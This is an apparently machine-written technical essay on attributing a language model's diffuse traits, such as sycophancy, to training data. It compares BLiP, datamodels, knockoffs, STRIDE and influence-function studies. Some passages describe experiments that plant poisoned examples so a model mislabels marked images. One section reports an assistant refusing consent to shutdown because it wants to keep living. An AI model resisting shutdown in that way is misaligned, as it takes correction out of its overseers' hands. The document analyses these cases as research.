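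Suppose examples 1 and 2 are near-copies, each with an inclusion probability of 0.50, and their pair has a probability of 0.99. Example 3 has a probability of 0.97, and q is 5%. Reporting {1, 2} and {3} has an expected value of 0.99/2 + 0.97 = 1.465. The expected share of false discoveries is the average of 1% and 3%, or 2%, which is below q. Reporting {1} instead of {1, 2} would raise the expected value slightly, to 1.47, but the expected share of false discoveries would be about 27%, well above q. Merging all three examples into one group would keep that share below q, but the expected value would be at most 0.33.

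Checking every combination of groups would take too long, so Spector and Janson first allow groups to be partly selected. This turns the task into a linear program, an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. In their tests, almost all groups were either fully selected or not selected at all, and an exact search decided the rest.

BLiP can handle hundreds of millions of candidate groups, so researchers don't have to choose one clustering in advance. For sycophancy, the candidates could include examples grouped by subject, source, style of praise and gradient similarity, at many levels of detail. BLiP would then report narrow groups where the evidence is strong enough to separate examples, and broad groups otherwise.

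#### The UK Biobank test

Spector and Janson tested BLiP on about 337,000 people and 19 million genetic variants from the UK Biobank. More than 40% of the variants had a correlation of at least 0.99 with a nearby variant. The outcomes were height, cardiovascular disease and two kinds of cholesterol. They applied BLiP to SuSiE results that Weissbrod and colleagues had already computed, and running BLiP took less than a minute per outcome.

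BLiP increased the resolution-weighted number of discoveries by 30% to 50%. The unweighted number rose by about 15% to 20% over SuSiE alone, so part of the gain came from narrowing down signals SuSiE had already found. Between 45% and 65% of the new discoveries had support from a separate study in a public catalog, about the same rate as in the original analysis, which is good evidence that they were no less reliable than the old ones.

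But BLiP is only as accurate as the probabilities it is given. Cui and colleagues found that SuSiE's probabilities were too high on UK Biobank data, probably because of many small effects, and BLiP has no general way to correct this. In Spector and Janson's simulations with 1,000 variables, SuSiE performed nearly as well as a more exact method when 10 variables had an effect. When more variables had an effect, SuSiE found far fewer of them than the more exact method did and exceeded the limit on false discoveries. Adding BLiP only partly solved the problem. A diffuse trait, with thousands of contributing examples, would be much harder.

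#### BLiP and duplicate examples

A group reported by BLiP still means "at least one of these". With 1,000 identical examples and the single-effect model, a group of 950 has an expected value of 0.95/950, which equals the whole cluster's value of 1/1,000, so BLiP's objective does not favor reporting the whole cluster.

The default weights also work poorly for diffuse traits. A cluster of 1,000 flattering answers that together cause most of a model's sycophancy would count as a thousandth of a discovery, while one odd example with a barely detectable effect would count as a full discovery. Spector and Janson allow other weights, including ones that depend on unknown quantities in the model. A weight based on a group's estimated effect on the trait would be more useful.

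### Measuring what a group contributes together

Another Bayesian approach avoids asking which example is the cause. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction on a test input would become without them. They treat the trained network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs, and measure similarity by the product of two examples' gradients. The score of a set S is:

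score(S) = ½ ln(variance without S / variance with S)

Suppose the training data is 1,000 copies of one example, which has a similarity of 1 to the test input, and the noise variance is 50. Removing one copy gives a score of 0.0005, and removing all of them gives 1.52. The single-copy scores add up to only 0.48, so scoring the set jointly captures redundancy that adding up individual scores misses.

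The method does not give the probability that an example is a cause. Its score for a single example also has no sign, so it could find examples relevant to a sycophantic answer without showing whether they made the model more or less sycophantic.

Tailor and colleagues also need an approximation for large datasets, so they measure the information gained by training on a set alone instead of the information lost by removing it. They prove that the two nearly agree when the noise is large. But in that case the main term of both is a sum of one contribution per example, so most of the correction for duplicates disappears. One of their tests was to recover training examples they had deliberately poisoned, which are a concentrated cause, not a diffuse one.

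### Where the analogy breaks

Even a perfect treatment of duplicates would leave other differences between DNA and training data.

#### Gradients change during training

An example's gradient depends on what the model has already learned, whereas a person's DNA is essentially fixed from conception. A flattering answer may have a large gradient early in training and almost none once the model flatters users by default. If a researcher calculates the columns from the finished model, the examples that taught the trait may look unimportant. Columns calculated from the starting model miss examples that matter only after the model has learned something else.

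This also undermines the regression's assumption that errors are independent. In genetics, the error term includes everything else that affects the outcome, such as diet and chance, and is roughly independent between unrelated people. Here, much of the error would come from treating gradients as fixed when they change during training. Similar prompts would tend to have similar errors, which the method could mistake for the effect of an example.

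#### The order of the data matters

If the 1,000 near-identical copies of praise in the earlier example arrive one at a time, the first raises the sycophancy score over 400 times as much as the last. If developers shuffle the data, different copies raise the score most. Yet removing any one copy and retraining would have the same small effect. A regression on one training run comes closer to identifying which examples moved the model during that run than which examples the trait depends on.

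#### Effects interact

Almost all fine-mapping methods build on multiple regression, as Li and Zhou note, and they usually assume that the effects of variants add up. Park and colleagues point out that most attribution methods make the same assumption. The assumption is a serious weakness when training examples are near-duplicates, because removing most of the copies can leave most of the trait in place.

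Interactions between examples also make it unclear what counts as a cause, because a redundant example may matter only once most of its copies are gone. Heo and colleagues' pairwise term describes how two examples overlap near the trained model. A credible set has no equivalent term, because it classifies each example's effect as zero or non-zero regardless of what else is in the data.

#### The correlation depends on the model

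Geneticists can measure the correlation between two variants from the people in a study, without knowing the outcome. The similarity between two training examples, however, depends on the model as well as the text. Tailor and colleagues calculate this similarity at the trained parameters so that it reflects the features the model uses. A small model might treat an answer offering sincere encouragement and one offering false praise as near-copies, while a larger model distinguishes them. A credible set for one model would then not carry over to the other, or even to an earlier version of the same model.

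Unlike geneticists, who cannot choose the DNA of the people they study, developers can choose which examples a model trains on. They can remove most of the correlation between examples by retraining the model on random subsets.

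## Retraining on random subsets, and effects too small to detect

Suppose a developer flips a separate coin for every training example, trains a model on the examples that come up heads, measures its sycophancy score, and repeats this many times. Whether a model trains on one answer is then uncorrelated with whether it trains on another, even if the two are identical. About a quarter of the models train on the first of two copies without the second, and another quarter on the second without the first.

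The developer can then fit a datamodel, an idea that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts a model's behavior from the list of examples it trained on. The simplest kind is linear:

φ(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wⱼ × (1 if example j is in S, otherwise 0)

S is the random subset and wⱼ is the estimated effect of example j. Because the coin flips are independent, wⱼ is roughly the average score of the models trained with example j minus the average score of those trained without it. A coin flip alone determines whether a model gets the example, so a real difference between the averages must come from the example and not from its neighbors, though the difference may be far too small to detect.

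### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose 1,000 flattering answers in a large dataset each add 0.01 points to a sycophancy score, or 10 points in total. Suppose also that retraining noise, the random variation between models trained on identical data, has a standard deviation of 2 points. To compare models with and without one particular answer, a developer needs this many training runs in each arm of the comparison:

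n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the effect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.01, n is about 628,000.

Testing all 1,000 answers one at a time would take more than 600 million runs. Random subsets would need only about 1.26 million runs for 80% power on each answer, because every run helps test every answer. That number would roughly triple with a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm among the 1,000 tests unlikely.

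Random halves of the data do poorly here because they all contain nearly the same number of flattering answers. A typical half has 500, give or take 16, so the choice of subset moves the score by a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, less than a twelfth of the noise.

### Assuming that only a few examples matter

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, need far fewer runs, but only if most examples have no effect. They estimate the average marginal effect (AME) of an example z, which is the average change from adding it to a random subset S of the other examples:

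AME(z) = E[φ(S with z) − φ(S)]

They first pick an inclusion probability p at random, then draw S by including each of the other examples with that probability. They vary p because redundancy can hide an effect in large subsets. In one test, they planted 50 poisoned images among 50,000 photographs to make a model mislabel any picture with a certain mark on it. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the mislabeling. The mislabeling weakened only in models trained on smaller subsets, somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data. If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the AME equals the Shapley value.

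Varying p makes the columns somewhat correlated again, since every example is more likely to be included in a run with a high p. Lin and colleagues remove this correlation by coding an example, up to a constant, as 1/p if it is in the subset and −1/(1 − p) if it is not. These values average to zero for any p, so the columns are uncorrelated, and the regression coefficients are proportional to the AMEs.

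They fit the regression with LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. If only k of the N examples have a non-zero AME, then with high probability:

error ≤ C √(k log N / M)

M is the number of models, C is a constant, and the error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all examples. For a given accuracy, M therefore only needs to grow in proportion to k log N.

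This requires far fewer training runs when k is small. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's preference data, with N = 260,000, k log N is about 1,250 if 100 examples matter, 250,000 if 20,000 matter, and 3.2 million if they all do. The last figure is more than twelve training runs per example, before counting the constant. The best earlier estimator of Shapley values needed on the order of N log log N runs, which is fewer than N log N.

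The constant matters too. To look for the 50 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues trained about 12,500 models from scratch. They found 54% of the images, and 97% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. They found 87% of the images with about 18,700 models made by fine-tuning the main model on each subset, which takes less compute per model.

The bound's error measure also suits concentrated effects better than diffuse ones. If an estimator assigns zero effect to each of the 1,000 flattering answers, it misses all 10 points of sycophancy, but its error is only √(1,000 × 0.01²), or 0.32. If a single answer caused all 10 points, the same estimate of zero would have an error of 10. Lin and colleagues show that their results still hold when the effects are approximately sparse, meaning that a small number of examples account for most of the total effect. This isn't true of 1,000 equal effects,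 because any 100 of them account for only a tenth of the total.

#### Controlling false discoveries

Lin and colleagues do control false discoveries, with a technique called knockoffs. For each example they add a fake column to the regression. They draw it with the same inclusion probability as the real one, but it plays no part in choosing the training data, so its coefficient can reflect only chance. Each example then gets a score:

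W = max(real coefficient, 0) − max(fake coefficient, 0)

An example with no effect is as likely to score −0.3 as +0.3. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Lin and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which the ratio of these two counts is at most a limit q, and select the examples above it. Their guarantee is slightly weaker than a limit on the usual false discovery rate:

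E[false selections / (all selections + 1/q)] ≤ q

With q at 10%, the denominator has an extra 10, so the guarantee is loose when the method selects only a few examples. In practice, average precision was above 95% in all the main poisoning tests.

Knockoffs limit false positives, but they don't make weak effects easier to detect. After 10,000 runs on random halves of the data, the estimated effect of each flattering answer would have a standard error of 0.04, four times the effect. Even before LASSO shrinks the coefficients, a real column's estimated effect would exceed its knockoff's only 57% of the time. The method would select few of the 1,000 answers, if any, and a developer could easily mistake the short list for evidence that the data is harmless.

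#### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) also avoids most of the retraining. It assigns training examples to random, overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the activations of a frozen model, meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. It fits the adjustments to make each subset's own examples more likely, to leave predictions on other examples unchanged, and to make the effects of different subsets add up. To attribute a test answer, it applies each adjustment in turn, records how much the loss on the answer changes, and uses LASSO to divide the changes among individual training examples.

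STRIDE was evaluated by the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. On four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE scored 0.16 to 0.18. The strongest rival scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and took too long to run on the largest, which STRIDE handled in about ten hours on a single processor. The scores are low in absolute terms, but they show that the imitated responses carry some information about real retraining.

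STRIDE depends heavily on sparsity, meaning that only a few training examples matter. In theory, the number of subsets it needs grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number that matter. Dagli and colleagues' largest test used 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million examples. That may be enough if about 50 examples matter, since k log(n/k) is then 617, but it may be far too few if 20,000 matter, since k log(n/k) is then about 127,000.

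Dagli and colleagues report that influence is sparse in pre-training, with a median of 53 to 56 examples given non-zero weight per test answer. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, LASSO produces short lists by design. On fine-tuning data, the median was between 16,732 and 80,672 examples, or about a third of each dataset, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning examples have a broader influence. But they used only 100 subsets for these tests, and only five for one dataset. With five subsets, that dataset's 251,963 examples can have at most 32 different patterns of membership, and no regression can separate the effects of examples that share a pattern.

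Also, the sparsity assumption applies to each answer separately. Even if every answer depended on just 55 training examples, a sycophancy score averaged over 500 prompts could depend on as many as 27,500.

### Evidence on retraining noise

The noise in the worked example is invented, but researchers have measured such noise in real models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. They trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single training examples, and compared the observed effects with those predicted by an attribution method that follows training step by step. The correlation was close to zero with one run per removed example, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs.

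Earlier researchers concluded from such near-zero correlations that influence methods cannot predict leave-one-out effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and their result supports this for a small network. A language model has far more training data, so each example usually matters less. If the effect of one example is inversely proportional to dataset size and the noise stays the same, detecting that effect in a dataset ten times larger takes a hundred times as many retraining runs.

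Averaging over training runs can also hide part of an example's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a toy regression in which removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. They also retrained networks without random tenths of the data and ranked these tenths by their effects on the average and on the variance. The top groups in the two rankings overlapped by only 8% for the concrete data and 11% for handwritten digits, about what chance would give. Similarly, some examples might leave the average sycophancy score unchanged but make it harder to predict which training runs will produce a sycophantic model.

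#### A leave-one-out test on a language model

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test on the language model GPT-2 small, with only 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. With another 50 runs on the full data for comparison, the test took 2,550 runs. Estimates from their method, a compressed form of the influence function, had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for the method it builds on.

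These figures probably understate how good the predictions are, since some noise remains even after 50 runs. They show that gradient methods can predict part of a single example's effect in a language model, but 2,550 runs covered only 5% of a tiny dataset.

Li and colleagues paired runs by using the same seeds with and without the removed example, which cancels part of the noise. In the flattery example, a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs would cut the number of runs per arm tenfold, to about 63,000, which is still far too many.

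#### Correcting validation scores for noise

Noise also lowers the scores that researchers use to compare attribution methods. To calculate a linear datamodeling score, they usually retrain a model on many random halves of the data and average several runs for each half. For each test item, they rank the halves by the model's actual output and again by the output the attribution method predicted. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over test items.

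Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much noise lowers this score. They derive the formula for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the rank correlation behaves almost identically:

measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance from retraining noise divided by the variance from the choice of subset. They found a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT on question-and-sentence pairs, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With the usual five runs per subset, a perfect attribution method would score about 0.77 on the images and at least 0.96 on the two text tasks.

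Their correction needs as few as two runs per subset. They estimate the noise from the spread between runs on the same subset and subtract it from the total variance before calculating the correlation. With two runs per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-run score as accurately as before with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a separate bias that comes from using few subsets. With this second correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score on the image task as 96 had without it.

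The low λ for the two text tasks is encouraging, but it describes a model's output on individual test items. In the flattery example, noise contributes a variance of 4 and the choice of subset only 0.025, so λ is 160. With five runs per subset, a perfect attribution method would score about 0.17, similar to STRIDE's scores on its own tasks. A low score can therefore mean bad attribution, noisy retraining or both.

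The correction would help little at this noise level. Estimating the 0.025 to within half its value would take about 11,000 subsets with five runs each. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues also limit how much variance they subtract, so the correction can at most double a score. If every example in a dataset contributed equally to a trait, all random halves would have the same expected score, and an attribution method would have no differences to predict, however many runs a developer did.

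### Randomizing whole groups

The effects of the 1,000 flattering answers are hard to detect individually but easy to detect as a group. Including or excluding all of them together changes the score by 10 points, which is five times the standard deviation of the noise. Three runs with the group and three without it would almost certainly reveal the difference. Medical researchers use the same kind of design when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients, and they call it cluster-randomized.

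A developer can also divide the 1,000 answers into smaller groups and flip a coin for each group. A regression then estimates the effects of all the groups from the same runs:

| Answers per group | Effect of one group | Standard deviation of the score due to the coin flips | Total runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1,260,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12,600 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 130 |
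| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Making the groups ten times larger cuts the number of runs by a factor of about a hundred, except in the last row, where a handful of runs is the practical minimum. However, larger groups give less information about individual answers. The six-run experiment shows that the group matters, but the result would be the same if one answer added all 10 points and the other 999 added nothing.

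A developer can use the experiment with ten groups of 100 to rule out the possibility that one answer is responsible, without measuring the effect of any single answer. If one answer were responsible, its group would have an effect of 10 points and the others none. If the effect is evenly spread, each group has an effect of about 1 point.

Lin and colleagues tested a two-level version of this design on about a million product reviews by 300,000 users. They sorted the users by time into 300 groups of 1,000 and planted poisoned reviews by 15 users, all in two of the groups. For each model, they included groups at random, then included users at random from those groups. They used regression to look first for groups that mattered and then for users within them. With 1,500 models, the two-level method found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms, while the one-level method had not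 yet found any.

That gain depended on the poison being in only two of the 300 groups. If the same 15 users had been spread over 15 groups, the first stage would have had to detect 15 weaker effects. Flattery is likely to be even more scattered, so here too, grouping answers by style would probably work better than grouping them by date or source.

Randomizing whole groups matters even more if the answers are redundant. In the earlier example with 1,000 near-copies, the score varies by a standard deviation of less than 0.003 depending on which random half is chosen, while removing all the near-copies lowers it by 0.95.

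## How concentrated influence scores are in large language models

Retraining a large language model on thousands of random subsets takes far too much computation, so researchers mostly rely on influence functions, which use gradients to score each training text. With scores for millions of texts, they can measure what share of the total influence on an answer comes from the highest-scoring texts. The top 1% would account for 1% of the influence if all the texts had the same score, and for nearly all of it if the model had learned its answer from a handful of texts. Two early studies of large models, from 2023 and 2024, found shares between these two extremes.

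### How a power law divides the total

In both studies, the highest scores roughly followed a power law. This means that the density of texts with a score of x is proportional to x^(−α), so a larger exponent α makes high scores rarer. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, works out how much of the total the top of such a distribution holds. If x_min is the lowest score that the power law covers, then for any threshold x:

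fraction of texts above x = (x / x_min)^(−(α−1))

share of the total they hold = (x / x_min)^(−(α−2))

Combining these gives the share held by the top fraction q, provided α is above 2:

share = q^((α−2)/(α−1))

When α is 3, the texts that score at least ten times the minimum make up 1% of all texts and hold 10% of the influence. The share depends heavily on the exponent:

| α | Share held by the top 1% |
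|---|---|
| 2.1 | 66% |
| 2.5 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 5% |

Newman gives an exponent of about 2.1 for personal wealth in the United States, which makes the distribution very top-heavy. A power law with an exponent of 4 also has a heavy tail, but 95% of the total lies outside the top 1%. A power law in influence scores is therefore not enough to show that a few texts are responsible.

When α is 3 or less, the variance of the scores is infinite. In practice, a few very high scores dominate the spread, and two samples from the same corpus can give quite different estimates of it. The highest score also grows with the number of texts n, roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). With α = 2.28, a corpus 100 times larger than the sample should contain a text about 37 times as influential as the most influential one in the sample.

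### The scan of five million sequences

Grosse and colleagues scored more than 5 million sequences of pre-training text for their influence on individual answers, which they call queries. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they fitted several kinds of distribution to each query's top 500 scores, or the top 0.01% of the scan. A power law fitted best for most queries. The three heaviest tails had exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57, and the paper's remarks on the other queries imply exponents mostly between 3 and 5.

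These exponents describe only 500 sequences. With an exponent of 2.28, the top five would hold about 37% of the influence of those 500, but the exponent doesn't show how the 500 compare with the other 5 million. Grosse and colleagues' notation is also inconsistent. Their formula for the fraction of texts above a threshold has α where Newman's has α − 1, but their remarks about infinite variance fit Newman's definition. If the printed formula is right, 2.28 becomes 3.28 in Newman's notation, and the top five would hold about 8%.

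Grosse and colleagues also found that, in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000, so even where influence was most concentrated, many texts contributed to the answer.

The absolute size of the scores supports this. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight queries and found no sequence that reached 1 and few above 0.1, which corresponds to an 11% rise in probability. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many sequences collectively.

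#### Queries about shutdown and role-play

Some queries concern how an AI assistant presents itself, which is closer to a trait than a factual answer is. In one, which has an exponent of 2.28, a user asks an assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, and an account of chronic illness in which the parts of a body argue with one another. These texts share few words with the answer but have a common theme of wanting to go on living.

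For a model with 810 million parameters, the sequences with the highest influence scores mostly shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about appointing Anglican bishops in the newly independent United States.

In another query, a user asks the assistant whether its "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" should trade favors, and the assistant advises against it. Grosse and colleagues show one influential sequence for each model. The smaller model's sequence shares the phrase "a race to the bottom" with the answer and has a score of 0.681, enough to nearly double the answer's probability. The larger model's sequence is about designing an AI agent's objectives and has a score of 0.126. This is only one pair of examples, but it fits the idea that larger models depend less on any one text.

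Grosse and colleagues found that the main influences on role-playing answers were examples or descriptions of similar behavior, and took this as evidence of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. If the same is true of flattery, fictional flatterers in the pre-training data could contribute to it. However, the study traced a fine-tuned assistant's answers only to pre-training data, so it did not measure how concentrated the influence of fine-tuning or preference data is. This gap matters because one form of sycophancy grows sharply during preference training in Olmo 3.

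### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared influence scores for factual and reasoning questions. They scored 5 million pre-training documents of 512 tokens each, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, 40 questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, which is its negative log probability.

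Individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on reasoning. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, they contained the answer to 7% for the smaller model and none for the larger one.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. For two slope questions with different numbers, the influence scores of all 5 million documents had a correlation of 0.89. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores had almost no correlation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were learning procedures from many documents that demonstrate them, instead of retrieving particular solutions.

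They measured concentration by plotting the logarithm of each score against the logarithm of its rank and fitting a line to the top 500 documents. A slope of −s means that the score falls in proportion to rank^(−s), which corresponds to a power law with α = 1 + 1/s. For questions that the models answered correctly, the average slopes were:

| Model and type of question | Slope | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
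| 7 billion, reasoning | −0.36 | 3.8 |
| 7 billion, factual | −0.34 | 3.9 |
| 35 billion, reasoning | −0.36 | 3.8 |
| 35 billion, factual | −0.32 | 4.1 |

For incorrectly answered questions, the slopes were between −0.33 and −0.38. All of these tails are much less top-heavy than the one for the shutdown query. Over the whole ranking, the top 5% of documents with positive scores accounted for about 20% of the positive influence.

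For the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, even though each document had less influence on reasoning. Both can be true because concentration measures the top documents' share of the total influence. Suppose the top documents supply 2 of 10 units of influence on a reasoning answer and 15 of 100 units on a factual one. Their share is larger for the reasoning answer (20% versus 15%), but their influence is 7.5 times as large for the factual answer.

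The difference may also be noise. The steepest slope for the larger model, −0.45, came from a question about the slope of a line, but the highest-ranked document for that question was about a lunar eclipse in 1946. Ruis and colleagues doubt that noise explains the whole difference, because noise should affect factual questions too.

### When positive and negative influence cancel

Both studies left out negative scores when they calculated these shares, and both warn that this could mislead. Suppose 100 sequences each raise the log probability of an answer by 0.1, for a total of 10, and another million sequences have random scores of either +0.0001 or −0.0001. The random scores almost cancel, with a typical sum of only about 0.1 in either direction, so the 100 sequences account for nearly all of the net influence. But the positive half of the random scores adds up to 50, so the 100 sequences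 account for only 10 out of 60, or 17%, of the positive total.

Grosse and colleagues therefore suspected that their figures understate how concentrated influence is, but they knew of no good way to correct them. Ruis and colleagues questioned whether it makes sense to report the shares at all. A few spuriously high scores, like that of the eclipse page, can also make influence look more concentrated than it is.

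### The effective number of contributors

A single index can summarize how widely influence is spread. If example i holds a share pᵢ of the total, the effective number of contributors is:

1 / Σ pᵢ²

If 1,000 examples hold equal shares, the index is 1,000. If one example holds everything, it is 1.

The index can badly misrepresent a mixed distribution. Suppose 100 examples hold 0.5% of the influence each and another 50,000 hold 0.001% each, so that each set holds half of the total. The sum of squares is:

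100 × 0.005² + 50,000 × 0.00001² = 0.0025 + 0.000005 = 0.002505

The effective number is therefore 399, but more than 400 examples produce the behavior. Removing the top 400 would leave 49.7% of the influence in place. The effective number is low because squaring makes small shares almost disappear, so the 50,000 examples contribute only 0.2% of the sum.

The entropy version of the index, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), gives more weight to small shares and equals about 4,470 for the same data. Reaching 90% of the total influence takes 40,100 examples. These figures differ by a factor of 100 and are all correct, so the full curve is a better guide than any one of them.

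For a power law with α above 3, the index approaches a fixed fraction of the number of examples:

(α−1)(α−3) / (α−2)²

At α = 4 this is 75%. If the exponents from Ruis and colleagues applied to the whole ranking and not just the top 500 documents, the effective number of contributors would be in the millions, and larger still for the full corpus, because the index counts only the examples that researchers have scored.

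### From one answer to a trait

The concentration curve for a trait depends on the curves for individual answers and on how much the influential examples overlap between them. Suppose a sycophancy test has 500 prompts, and for each prompt 100 examples account for half of the influence. If the same 100 examples influence every prompt, they also account for half of the influence on the average score. If every prompt has its own 100, that half is spread over 50,000 examples, each accounting for about 0.001% of the total.

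The correlations that Ruis and colleagues found suggest that reasoning questions of the same type are closer to the shared pattern and factual questions are closer to the separate one. Opening an answer with praise may be more like a procedure, since it works the same way for a poem and a business plan. Agreeing with a user's false claim may depend more on what the model has learned about the subject.

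Which examples score highest also depends on the model. Ruis and colleagues gave the same 36 prompts to both of their models, which had trained on the same data. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.02, and the highest was 0.19. Two models can therefore have similar concentration curves but different top-scoring documents.

Near-duplicates also distort the curve because identical copies get identical scores. Copies of a text the model has only partly learned can fill the top of the ranking, while copies of a text it has learned thoroughly can all rank low, as the 1,000 near-copies did in the earlier example.

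The curve adds up scores for single examples, so it ignores how examples interact. Sindlinger and colleagues chose facts and grammatical patterns that should depend on specific training sentences, and still found that interactions played a considerable role. Interactions are likely to matter more for a broad trait such as sycophancy.

#### A heavy tail without dependence on the tail

An ability can have a heavy-tailed influence distribution and still develop without most of the data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origins of induction heads in language models with between 14 million and 160 million parameters. Induction heads are small model components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appears earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

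The influence scores followed a power law, and the top 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence. The highest-scoring samples were highly repetitive, such as computer markup and strings of meaningless characters. Yet induction heads still developed when Chen and colleagues randomly excluded 95% of the samples in the relevant period of training. When they excluded high-scoring samples instead, the heads formed more slowly but eventually reached a similar strength.

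Chen and colleagues describe the heads as a collective property of the training data and say the high-scoring samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. The parallel with sycophancy is loose, because predicting repetition is useful in almost any text, unlike flattery. But the result shows that a steep curve can reflect which examples teach a behavior fastest rather than which ones the behavior depends on.

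### Influence by region of the corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, so *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averages them over large parts of the corpus. Matlin and colleagues sorted Olmo 3's pre-training data into 576 regions, each combining one of 24 topics, such as literature, with one of 24 formats, such as customer support. The training mix repeats high-quality documents, so its 3.87 billion entries include only 1.26 billion different documents. The researchers removed the repeats and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, for a total of 5.68 million.

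They scored these documents against the questions in four tests. SocialIQA covers common sense about people and social situations, ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning, and two parts of a test called MMLU cover knowledge of social science and of science and technology. A region's score is the average over its documents D and the test's questions Q:

region score = Σ s(document, question) / (|D| × |Q|)

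A target averaged over thousands of questions is closer to a trait score than a single answer is. But because the method scales all gradients to the same length, the scores reflect how closely the direction of a document's gradient matches that of the question's gradient, not the size of the document's effect.

Matlin and colleagues report that positive influence on SocialIQA was spread far more evenly over topics and formats, while positive influence on the other three tests came mainly from technical documentation. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives correlations of 0.06 to 0.22 between SocialIQA's regional scores and those of the other tests, compared with 0.76 to 0.86 among the other tests themselves.

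Customer-support texts about literature complicate this description because they scored 16 standard deviations above the average region for SocialIQA. A single value of 16 accounts for about 44% of the total variance among 576 standardized scores. The study's color maps stop at 2.5 standard deviations, so they make this region look much less extreme than it is.

The region is also tiny. It contains about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that Matlin and colleagues classified, or 0.003%. Its score describes a typical document in the region, not the region's total contribution. Even if each document in it had 100 times the average influence, the region would supply only about 0.3% of the total. Matlin and colleagues sampled the regions equally so they could measure small ones, and they note that finding the regions with the most total influence would require sampling in proportion to size.

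#### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues then tested the scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to make it forget chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's interactive companion, they had the model forget the 200 highest-scoring documents in each topic and compared the damage with that from forgetting 1,000 random documents in the same topic. With 24 topics and three runs each, this gave 72 comparisons per test:

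| Test | Extra accuracy lost, in percentage points (median) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Forgetting the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage on SocialIQA than forgetting five times as many random ones, but slightly less on ARC-Challenge. The comparisons were within topics, so for SocialIQA they support the ranking of documents more directly than the ranking of regions.

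According to the study, SocialIQA was the test with the most evenly spread influence, but it was also the most sensitive to forgetting a few selected documents. Better measurement may be part of the reason, since SocialIQA had 10,000 questions, more than three times as many as any other test, and averaging over them would have removed more of the noise from its scores.

Unlearning documents also differs from never having trained on them. Pushing a model away from 200 documents can weaken abilities it would have learned anyway from millions of similar ones. For example, making a model forget 200 flattering answers might make it much less sycophantic, even though retraining it without those answers would leave it as sycophantic as before.

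## What happens when the top-ranked examples are removed
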